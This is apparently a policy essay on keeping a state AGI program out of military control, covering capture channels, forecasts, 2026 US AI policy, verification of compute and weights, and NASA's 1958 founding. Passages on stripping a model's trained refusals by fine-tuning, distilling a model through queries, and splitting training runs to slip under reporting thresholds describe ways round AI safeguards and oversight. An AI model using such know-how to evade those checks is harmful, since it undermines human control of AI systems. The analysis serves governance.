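# Legal and organizational firewalls for keeping a state AGI program civilian

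## What a civilian firewall is, and where state AI programs stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, but a government could start a project or take over a company's. In a state AGI program, a government decides whether to train the system and holds the resulting system. Armed forces and intelligence services could use it in nearly everything they do, so they would have strong reasons to steer the program or claim what it produces.

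A firewall is a rule or an organizational boundary meant to stop the military from directing or using a civilian program. It guards against military capture, in which defense or intelligence agencies take over a civilian program's direction, resources or output, in law or in practice. Capture can happen without any change to the program's founding law. For example, a program can keep its civilian director and charter while defense agencies take most of its computing time.

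The definition of a state program is narrow and follows *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the write-up of a 2025 forecasting workshop. The workshop's organizers marked the boundary with two hypothetical cases. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it, but never does, and the company releases the model itself. In the second, the government stays out of training, but a law obliges the company to hand over a copy of any model with militarily important abilities. Neither counts as a government-led project, because the government lacks the finished model in the first case and control of training in the second. A military can therefore obtain very advanced AI without a state program, and a firewall around a state program covers only some of the ways it could do so.

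### Three meanings of "civilian"

Promises to keep a program civilian can mean three quite different things.

Civilian control of the armed forces means that elected politicians and their appointees command the soldiers. President Trump appealed to this principle in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June 2026 order on AI in the national security agencies, which speaks of an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" running through civilian and military leaders. Every American weapons program satisfies the principle. An AGI project under the Secretary of Defense would satisfy it too, and would be wholly military. (The Defense Department now also goes by the name Department of War. The memorandum itself has both "Secretary of War" and "DOD", and they refer to one department.)

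A civilian agency is one outside the defense and intelligence establishment, though it may still do military work. The Energy Department, for example, is a civilian agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. In a memorandum, the White House also told the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, the department's AI research program. The program's founding order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), already requires its platform to meet classification rules.

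Whether a program has no military work depends on what it does, so even a program inside a defense department could meet this standard. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, builds flood defenses. This is the most demanding of the three standards and the hardest for a general-purpose technology to meet.

A government can truthfully call an AGI project civilian even while the project trains models for the armed forces. Placing the project in a civilian agency creates a firewall only if another rule limits what the agency may do for the military and what the military may take from it.

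### The channels of capture

Capture can happen gradually and without a decree, through at least five channels, and lawmakers have a different tool for each.

| Channel | How capture happens | Device aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Defense or intelligence officials decide when training starts and stops, or what the system is for | A lead agency: the body that the law makes responsible for directing the program. A charter restriction: a clause in the founding law or treaty on what the program may work on, or for whom |
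| Budget | Military money pays for the computing and brings military requirements with it | A separate civilian appropriation, or a joint program with written cost shares and decision rights |
| Staff | Officers and intelligence personnel fill key posts, or a president dismisses a director who resists | Limits on secondment. Removal protection: a rule that lets an official be dismissed only for stated causes |
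| Secrecy rules | Classification hides part of the work from civilian managers, legislators and the public | A classified annex: a secret part of a law, directive or plan, which can confine the secret work to stated limits. An oversight board with security clearances |
| Access to the product | The military receives the model, or a right to run it | A use agreement: written terms on which the military may use the program's systems |

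The devices overlap. An oversight board may watch every channel, and a lead agency, such as the one the NASA Space Act created for civil space in 1958, usually gets its own budget and hiring power along with its authority. But a device that blocks one channel can leave another open. Access needs particular attention because AI differs in this respect from a rocket or a reactor. Anyone who holds a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, can run the model and alter it, including by fine-tuning, which means training it further for a particular purpose, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A defense agency with a copy of the weights therefore has little need to run the program that made them.

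The June memorandum shows all of these channels operating in ordinary government AI policy, without an AGI program. The White House told national security agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay". It ordered a plan for secure computing facilities, a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work, and a classified annex within 90 days. It also ordered exchanges of data and models among the defense, energy and intelligence agencies.

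One provision directly affects use agreements: agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the forces depend. It covers commercial entities and adversaries, so it does not apply to a civilian agency of the same government. Still, a department that has won such terms from its vendors would probably resist a Department of Energy veto.

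### What a 2025 panel expected

The organizers of the 2025 workshop knew of no earlier estimate that used a structured forecasting method to assess how likely a state AGI program is and who would run it. Existing opinions differed widely. They cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and a figure of 13% on the forecasting site Metaculus for a government project developing "transformative AI".

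The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom eleven took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five had inside knowledge of US AI policy from past jobs at the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory, the CIA and the intelligence community's research agency, and in the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. They met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each participant first entered a private forecast with reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. The organizers then showed them data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five "reference classes", or groups of comparable cases, such as megaprojects and dual-use technologies. After a discussion, the participants made their final forecasts. The protocol does not require consensus, and the organizers averaged the answers.

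They asked about a system they called AIR-10, rather than AGI by name. AIR-10 would speed up the algorithm research of leading AI teams tenfold. Assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, participants put the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it at 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11 to 61%. The policy experts gave a higher estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%). A consortium of several laboratories under government leadership accounted for 14 percentage points of the total, and a single willing contractor for 9. The rest was split among a government laboratory, the nationalization of a company partway through, and legal compulsion of a private firm.

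Three participants thought national security concerns could compel the government to step in, particularly if China came close to matching American AI. But four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the system might arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to organize anything. Three others thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, which matters for firewalls.

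The organizers then asked who would control a government-led project. On average, respondents gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would have primary control, and a 54% chance that some other part of the government would. Policy experts again gave a higher chance of military or intelligence control than forecasters did, 53% against 40%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a 16% chance of a project run by the military or an intelligence agency and an 18% chance of one run by civilians. Both figures assume that the system arrives in the United States by 2035.

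Four participants reasoned that the main motive for such a project would be national security, which makes a security agency its natural home. Three pointed to the Defense Department's large budget and the bipartisan support for its spending, and one to its record in advanced research. Each reason against the Defense Department came from a single participant: a project inside the Pentagon would look bad; it might have to exclude foreign nationals, a serious drawback because many of them work at the leading laboratories; the Energy Department has more high-performance computing; a project set up in a hurry might have to bypass the normal military chain of command; and the first such system would probably not be military, with the Defense Department controlling a later version fine-tuned for its own purposes.

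That last reason counts toward civilian control only because the organizers defined an agency as having primary control if its officials made most of the decisions on starting and stopping development and on deployment. A project run by the Energy Department that sent the Pentagon a copy of the weights could therefore count as civilian. The 46% estimate covers only one channel of military capture, which is direction of the project. The chance that the military would get substantial use of the result must be higher, perhaps much higher. Two participants disagreed about who would have the final say over a project at an Energy Department site with Defense Department help.

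A simple average across the historical reference classes gives a 77% chance of military or intelligence control, which is higher than the panel's forecast. Participants never saw this figure because the organizers had not yet analyzed the cases that way, but it would probably have changed their minds a little. On the main question, they did see the historical data, which implied 59% when weighted equally. Eight of the eleven raised their forecasts in response, yet the group still finished at 34%, and the initial forecasts predicted the final ones closely (an R² of 0.9). The history may also deserve less weight because, as one participant noted, the government has led relatively fewer technology projects since the Cold War.

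None of these numbers is strong evidence. In a group of eleven, one person moving from 46% to 90% shifts the average by four points. Several participants at first misread the question about military control, which made their early answers invalid. The organizers knew of only two studies supporting the accuracy of this family of methods over such long periods, and warned that the true uncertainty could be wider than the stated intervals. The numbers show only that informed people considered a state program a real possibility and military control of it roughly as likely as not.

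### The position in late 2026

A state AI program already has official advocates. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes the recommendation and notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons considers this framing one of the least examined parts of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a civilian firewall because the US Army ran it.

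No such program appears in the official statements and press coverage of federal AI policy from June to early December 2026. A secret one could still exist, as the wartime precedent shows. The June memorandum permits national security agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products do not meet their security or mission needs, but that is much less than a project to build AGI.

The administration has instead set up a coordinating body. On 4 October 2026, days after the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on safety controls, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology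 officer. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff. Its task is to report within 120 days on risks, opportunities and the government's role, and it will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

Despite the name, neither the task force nor the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is an AGI program. On 29 September Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon therefore renamed its AI office on 13 November, and the office's head spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) explains that the term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that existing programs continue unchanged.

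At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force formally set itself up for 120 days, until 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, and his job includes designing how AI laboratories warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The group discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. On 3 December members met the companies that signed the accord and agreed on dates for external auditors, board committees and internal controls. None of the points in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns the government training or owning models.

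The United States is not running a state program by the workshop's definition, because the companies decide what to train and keep what they make. But the security agencies have taken a leading role in overseeing private AI. An intelligence chief chairs the main coordinating body, and a Pentagon official is designing the channel for reporting security failures to the government. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the intelligence agencies had also sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Each of these arrangements has an obvious justification in cybersecurity, but they also mean that a state program founded now would start with defense and intelligence officials already involved.

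Congress has not legislated on any of this. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization. Her objection concerned safety rules, but it applies equally to firewalls, because the task force has no founding statute that Congress could have used to impose a charter restriction or a removal protection. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarizes the task force's charter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. The charter allows the task force's work to continue beyond the 120 days or its functions to pass to a government agency. The reported terms do not specify whether that agency would be civilian.

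## Where to draw the line between civilian and military AI

Lawmakers who want a firewall have to decide where in the making of an AI system to put it. A control point is any stage or resource at which a rule could separate civilian from military work. The table lists eight control points, roughly in the order a project reaches them. The training run is the long computation that produces the model's weights. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the operator's machines, and users only send queries and receive answers.

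| Control point | Who would hold the gate | What an inspector could observe | How the military gets around it | Civilian work it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The legislature and its auditors | Appropriations, contracts, transfers between agencies | Pays for chips or staff from its own budget, part of which is secret | Shared facilities and jointly funded research |
| Computing power | The agency that runs the data centers | Number and location of chips, power use, hours given to each user | Uses its own chips or rents commercial ones | Little if the rule bars only military users, much if it caps the total |
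| Training data | The project's data managers | Lists and samples of datasets | Adds the missing data later by fine-tuning | Chemistry, aviation, medicine, cybersecurity |
| Training run | The project director, or a board with a veto | Code, chip activity, test results | Waits for the run to end and takes the weights | Any ability that also has a military use |
| Weights | Whoever runs the servers that store them | Access records, outgoing data traffic | Obtains an order for a copy, or steals one | Outside research on the model, use without a connection |
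| Fine-tuning | Whoever has the weights | Training jobs and their data, if they run on civilian machines | Runs the job on its own machines | Adaptation by hospitals, laboratories and firms |
| Hosted service | The operator | Accounts, queries, answers | Disguises queries, or trains another model on the answers | Work by users who need privacy from the operator |
| Final application | The department that fields it | The finished product and its test records | Classifies the product | Almost none |

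### What inspectors can see before and during training

Funding is easy to trace but is a poor guide to use, because an appropriation for a general-purpose model pays for civilian and military abilities at once. It is also hard to keep defense money out. Participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* listed the difficulty of winning large appropriations among the obstacles to a state project, and a civilian agency short of funds would struggle to refuse a defense contribution.

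Chips are easier to track than datasets or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the ingredients of AI by how specialized they are and how large a physical footprint they have. High-end chips are specialized and have a large footprint, while datasets and algorithms have a small one. The paper builds on this with compute accounting, a method that resembles a financial audit. A developer declares what its chips did, and a verifier checks that the declared jobs account for all the available computing.

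An audit of this kind needs a complete list of data centers, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcement fails first at compiling one. Inspectors with access to a known site can stop a violation, if necessary by cutting the power. Hidden sites become harder to find as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Both papers concern agreements between states that distrust each other. Within one country, by contrast, a civilian agency may know where the defense data centers are but have no right to enter them.

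A ban on military training data may do less to limit a model's abilities than it seems to. Baker and colleagues mention limits on weapons data as one way to write a rule against military models, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. Their methods might confirm that 90% of a model's training data complies with a rule but miss a violation in the last few percent, and such a violation takes little computing power. A more basic problem is that a general-purpose model that has learned aerodynamics and chemistry for civilian engineering can already answer many of the questions a weapons designer would ask.

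The training run is the best-observed stage. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights, training usually runs on uniform, purpose-built clusters, while inference (running the finished model for users) is spread across rented chips, shared data centers and distant sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a verifier could keep a register of chip activity and rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. She designed the board for safety, but its veto could also support a firewall between civilian and military AI.

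Developers can evade even this gate by splitting a training run into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a calculation by the research organization RAND that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM could be hidden as 58 jobs of 10^22 each, all below a reporting threshold. A defense agency dealing with a state program would rarely need to do this, because it could let the civilian run finish and ask for the trained model.

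The military already controls the check on AI at the final application stage. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites a Defense Department directive that requires testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This testing checks whether weapons work as intended, but it gives the civilian agency no say in whether its model goes into them. Much military use, such as planning or sorting intelligence, also involves no weapon that an inspector could examine.

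### A worked example

Suppose a civilian agency trains a base model with 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a defense agency then fine-tunes it for military planning with 10^24 operations, or 0.1% of the original. This ratio is plausible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, and describes it as too widespread for regulators to track.

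Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The base model then takes about 29 million chip-days, or about 290 days on 100,000 chips. The military version takes about 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on 1,000 chips. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips, the base model needs a site of about 100 megawatts. The military version needs only about one megawatt, which is well below the size that is reliably detectable by satellite.

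Suppose the civilian board has a perfect veto over the training run of 10^27 operations. It chooses the data, monitors every chip and can stop the work at any time. If the defense agency has no copy of the weights, the veto is powerful, because building an equivalent model on the agency's own 1,000 chips would take about 79 years. Once the agency receives a copy, it no longer needs the training run, only the month of fine-tuning, which it can do on its own machines with its own data. It can remove the refusals that the civilian developers trained into the model and run it without any external filters they added.

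The board's only remaining leverage is the next model. AI advances so quickly that a military customer will soon want a newer one, which the board can withhold. This gives the board bargaining power over future releases but no control over the copy the military already has.

Compute accounting would not help the board either. An audit accurate to within 1% would leave 10^25 operations unexplained, enough to hide ten such fine-tuning jobs in the civilian project alone. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to tell small violations from noise using methods based on sampling and approximation, and they limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

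With hosted access, the weights stay on civilian machines, so the defense agency must either use the model as it is or ask the operator to fine-tune it. To get the 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, the agency must submit a request with the dataset attached, which a civilian official can read and refuse. The operator records the account, time and text of every later query, and can compare the queries with the declared purpose, block some kinds of request, or suspend the account.

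Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing that data with a large model. Reviewing the records is harder. Military queries may be classified, so the civilian reviewers need clearances, and the log becomes a target for spies. Irregular and Anthropic have published a design for "confidential inference", in which protected hardware can hide users' data as well as the model's weights. A defense agency that insisted on hiding its queries from the operator would be using the civilian service without civilian oversight. Baker and colleagues suggest compromises, including short storage periods and random samples chosen by the verifier. They also suggest letting large users keep their own logs and submit them on request. That would work poorly for a firewall, because the military would hold the evidence of its own use.

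Logs are also limited because they record what a user asked but not what the user did with the answer. A question about moving fuel over damaged roads could come from a relief agency or an armored division. A user could also train a second model on the answers so that it imitates the first, a technique known as distillation. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, report security researcher Sella Nevo's view that no reliable defense against this kind of extraction yet exists. However, imitating a large model would probably take a great many queries, and a log would show a sudden surge in them.

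### Why inspectors can count plutonium but not weights

Proposals to control AI often borrow from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), inspectors keep accounts of all the nuclear material in a country, back them up with seals and cameras, and visit each facility on a schedule based on its type and how much material it holds and processes.

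The accounts use a unit called the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert that much between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the figure depends partly on budgets. The US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and adopting that number would roughly double the required inspections.

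Nuclear material accounting depends on conservation of matter. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kilograms short. Copying a set of model weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds it in place learns nothing about how many copies exist. There is also no threshold number of copies to watch for, because a single copy can run on as many chips as its holder can supply. Reactor fuel also differs physically from bomb material, and the IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in weapons only if it is enriched to 20% or more. Model weights have no equivalent distinction, because the same weights can be used to plan a vaccination campaign or a bombing campaign.

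Counting copies is also impractical because a model's weights can fit on an inexpensive drive. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Baker and colleagues price a drive of that size at $90. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected the practice to become less common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly documented, confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than finding a plutonium store intact, because a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place.

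A model's size offers a little protection against copying. Transferring the two-terabyte model takes under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days over one throttled to 10 megabits per second. An operator can therefore limit outgoing traffic and watch for long transfers. This works against thieves and disloyal staff, but not against an official who signs an order for a copy. It also does not stop people who know how to train such models from taking that knowledge with them when they leave. A military officer on secondment to a civilian project could do so without using any of the 44 attack vectors that RAND has identified against such "algorithmic insights".

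The nuclear comparison works better for chips, which, like centrifuges, are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count. But a chip count indicates only how much computing a program could do, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the isotopes and centrifuges that IAEA inspectors measure. A firewall would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would also have to establish whom the capabilities serve.

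### Early gates and late gates

The case for an early gate is that there is less to monitor. A state program might carry out a handful of large training runs a year, at known sites, and one decision about a run governs everything that follows from it. Once the model is in service, it may receive millions of queries a day.

An early gate requires a board to decide before anyone knows how the model will be used. To keep the model militarily useless, the board would have to withhold knowledge of chemistry, computer security, logistics and much else that civilians need, and even then fine-tuning could restore some of it. An early gate also covers less than it used to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when the model answers a question, after training has ended.

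Restricting AI at the point of use burdens civilians much less than restricting it earlier, because an operator can serve a hospital and refuse a military targeting cell that wants the same model. This approach requires constant attention and many judgment calls. It also requires control of the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every running copy, and they consider it promising to keep the weights inside a data center and monitor it closely.

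The best place for the main line is the transfer of model weights. Deciding who receives them is the last single decision that covers all later uses, and most civilians lose little if they can reach the model through a hosted service. Outside researchers who want to examine the weights do lose something, as do users without an internet connection. The weakness of this line is that a mistaken transfer is permanent. Nobody can be sure of recovering a copy of the weights, whereas an operator who wrongly gives a military user hosted access can close the account the next day. It would make sense for a founding law to require a separate and higher approval for transferring weights than for granting hosted access.

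### Hosted access on isolated networks

Armed forces have a serious objection to relying on a service in a civilian data center, because they may be unable to reach it. They handle secrets on networks with no connection to the internet, and they expect to fight where an enemy is jamming or cutting communications.

The analyst should get the service inside the classified network, while the weights stay under civilian control. The closest existing example is OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, though there a company takes the place of the civilian agency. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon gets the models in classified environments only through the cloud, while the company runs its own safety filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) also reported that the deal excluded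 "edge" systems such as aircraft and drones, and that the parties had apparently not yet signed a formal contract. OpenAI argues that excluding edge systems rules out fully autonomous weapons. That seems too strong, since a model on a distant server could direct a drone for as long as the link held. But the arrangement shows that a classified customer can accept a model without taking the weights.

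Whether the defense establishment would accept AI from a civilian agency depends partly on security. Tschirhart and Stockton report Nevo's judgment that a Manhattan Project for AI would need Security Level 5, the top level of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes this level as a posture that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. AI data centers are not on course to resist advanced state attackers, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The defense establishment could reasonably argue that it should guard the model weights itself, but full access would let it copy them.

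A purpose-built facility could ease the problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a Level 5 design that separates the system into sealed parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. RAND believes builders could start today with proven technology and recommends the facilities for national security. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Soldiers could guard the building while civilians ran the machines, and a rule could require one official from each side to approve any copying. The National Security Agency adopted a similar two-person rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks.

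No such facility fits on a submarine. Where a crew must run the model without any outside connection, the weights have to be on board, and the civilian agency can only try to lock them into the hardware. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security, protected computing for weights and other components came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. The module still has to be designed and built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists chips that stop working without a regularly renewed license among the technologies that need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to deploy them widely. It assumes that a state with specialized laboratories can open and alter individual chips. The armed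 forces of a country able to build AGI would certainly have access to such laboratories, so hardware locks would slow the military down and perhaps leave evidence of tampering. A civilian agency could limit the damage by supplying a smaller model, trained only for the task the crew needs, and keeping the general model ashore.

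## Putting a civilian agency in charge: the NASA Space Act

The obvious way to keep a state program out of military hands is to put a civilian agency in charge, and the best-known American example is NASA. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958, less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. At the time, the armed forces launched every American satellite, and both the Army and the Air Force hoped to lead the American space effort.

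### How the Act divides the work

In section 102(b), Congress made a civilian agency responsible for the space activities that the United States sponsors, but gave the Defense Department those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons systems, military operations or national defense. The President decides which agency is responsible for each activity.

The full text, in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), does not define "peculiar to" or "primarily associated with", the two halves of the test. In ordinary English, work "peculiar to" weapons, such as designing a warhead, has no civilian use. Work "primarily associated with" weapons may have civilian uses, but its main uses are military. A parenthesis also extends the exception to any research "necessary to make effective provision for the defense of the United States". Day, in *Invitation to Struggle*,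 a history of civilian and military relations in space, calls the resulting line "purposely blurry".

Because the wording settles so little, the procedures around it matter more. Section 201 required the President to survey all space activities, draw up a comprehensive program, assign responsibility for the major projects and settle disputes between agencies. He could also let NASA and the Defense Department pursue the same activity at the same time, even after giving one of them the main responsibility, so an assignment did not give NASA exclusive rights to the work.

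A National Aeronautics and Space Council advised the President on his duties under the Act but had no power to make decisions. The President chaired it, and the other permanent members were the Secretaries of State and Defense, the NASA Administrator and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons. He could add one more official and up to three private citizens.

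Congress created a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee for routine contact, with equal numbers of members from NASA and from the Defense Department and military services. The president appointed the chairman, who could be a serving officer. NASA and the Defense Department had to keep each other "fully and currently informed" through the committee.

If the two agencies disagreed, either the Administrator or the Secretary of Defense could appeal to the President, whose decision was final. The grounds for appeal included a "failure to act", so the Secretary of Defense could appeal if NASA refused a military request.

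Section 302 was the strongest provision for the civilian side. For four years, it let the President move units of other departments into NASA if their work related primarily to NASA's. From 1959 he had to report each planned transfer to Congress and wait 60 days, during which the two houses could block it by resolution. Section 302 gave him no matching authority to move parts of NASA to the Defense Department.

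The Act did little to keep NASA's results from the military. Section 102(c)(6) lists sharing discoveries of military value with defense agencies among the space program's aims, and it calls for those agencies to share discoveries useful to NASA. Another clause let NASA and other departments transfer space vehicles to each other without payment. The Administrator and his deputy had to come from civilian life, but NASA could hire retired officers and, with the President's approval, borrow serving ones. The Administrator worked under the President's "supervision and direction" and had no legal protection from removal.

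Of the channels of capture, the Act dealt mainly with direction. It let staff move between NASA and the military under certain conditions, and it encouraged military access to what NASA produced.

### Why Eisenhower chose a civilian agency

Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run the whole space program. At a meeting with Republican senators on 4 February 1958, by Day's account, he thought military space programs mattered most and that a separate agency would duplicate work. James Killian, his science adviser, doubted that the military would look after the interests of civilian scientists. Vice President Richard Nixon argued that a program entirely separate from the military would most help the country's position in the world.

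A month later Eisenhower had changed his mind. A White House memorandum of 5 March by his staff secretary, Goodpaster (1958), in *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency*, records a meeting that rejected both a combined program and one housed entirely in the Defense Department. Eisenhower wanted space research to be mainly civilian, but accepted that the military might later use the discoveries. He also doubted that committees alone could coordinate a large government program, though Congress then gave him two committees.

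In his *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* of 2 April, Eisenhower (1958) made the public case for a civilian agency. He argued that space exploration promised scientific knowledge, that it needed the full cooperation of scientists at home and abroad, and that a civilian setting would emphasize the country's peaceful intentions. None of these reasons required NASA to avoid military work, and in the same message Eisenhower said he expected the new agency to do research for "strictly military" purposes, as its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, already did for military aircraft and missiles.

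Two further motives were less public. One was Eisenhower's distrust of the rivalry among the services. In December 1957 the Air Force set up a Directorate of Astronautics, and his officials had the order revoked within three days. In February 1958 he put the military space projects under the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new office that answered to the Secretary of Defense. NASA was the other body he used to take control of space projects away from the services.

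The other motive was spying. In 1955 a presidential panel had proposed launching a small scientific satellite first, to set a legal precedent for passing over other countries that reconnaissance satellites could then follow. The government chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket for the scientific satellite partly because it had no direct connection to a weapon. Air University Press' *The Other Space Race*, a review of Nicholas Sambaluk's book on Eisenhower's space policy, describes how Air Force plans for armed spacecraft threatened this approach. A visibly peaceful space program helped to protect an intelligence program, and it is a fairly safe inference that this influenced the choice of a civilian agency in 1958.

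### How presidents sorted the projects

The first hard case was human spaceflight, which the Act did not mention. According to *Birth of NASA*, a NASA history, the Air Force asked on 24 July 1958 for $106.6 million to put a man in orbit by June 1960. ARPA's director refused to approve the plan, explaining that Eisenhower and his advisers saw no valid military role in it. In August Eisenhower gave human spaceflight to NASA.

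No one had to decide what "primarily associated" meant. The Air Force had justified the flights largely as medical research on how the body reacts to space, and Day observes that NASA was better suited to that research. A civilian astronaut program also made better propaganda, if the goal was national prestige. The Air Force kept Dyna-Soar, a winged spacecraft that an Air Force pilot would fly, although nobody had clearly defined its mission.

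NASA also needed laboratories and rockets. It started with more than 8,000 employees and over $100 million from the aeronautics committee, plus $117 million from the Defense Department for space projects. Eisenhower used his transfer power to move Vanguard and some related projects to NASA on 1 October 1958, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory on 3 December. The laboratory was an Army research center in California with expertise in guidance, communications and satellites. The Army gave it up fairly readily because it could keep using the research no matter who ran the laboratory.

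The Army's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, took much longer to transfer. Wernher von Braun and his engineers had launched the first American satellite and had a large budget. The Army negotiated a gradual handover. In the autumn of 1959 the Defense Department planned to give the team's big new rocket, Saturn, to the Air Force, but officials then concluded that the military did not need a booster that large, and Saturn went to NASA instead. Eisenhower notified Congress of the main transfer on 14 January 1960. Von Braun's division moved to NASA between March and July, with 150 German scientists and engineers and thousands of other staff.

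These transfers made NASA far more independent than the wording of section 102(b) alone could have. An agency that had to borrow all its rockets from the Air Force would have had little power to refuse it anything. But the military's lack of interest made the biggest transfer easier.

The Liaison Committee failed at its main task. At a meeting on launch vehicles in December 1958, Air Force representatives described their upper stages to NASA but left out the Agena B, which they were considering for reconnaissance satellites. NASA went ahead with a similar stage, Vega, and signed contracts for it in March and May 1959. The Air Force authorized formal development of the Agena B that spring without telling NASA. NASA gradually learned of the project and canceled Vega in December 1959. The duplication cost $16 million, and Day reports that government auditors put most of the blame on the Air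 Force.

The Space Act required NASA and the Defense Department to keep each other "fully and currently informed" but provided no way to enforce this duty. NASA could not inspect Air Force projects, so it depended on the Air Force to disclose them. NASA could have appealed to the President, but only about projects it already knew about.

In his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments to the National Aeronautics and Space Act* (January 1960), Eisenhower asked Congress to abolish both the Council and the Liaison Committee, but he wanted to keep the appeal to the President. A single civil-military program, he wrote, "does not exist and is in fact unattainable". The committee ended that September, when NASA and the Defense Department agreed to set up an Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board. According to Day, the board's importance has varied with the issue and the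 people on it. The Council lasted until 1973.

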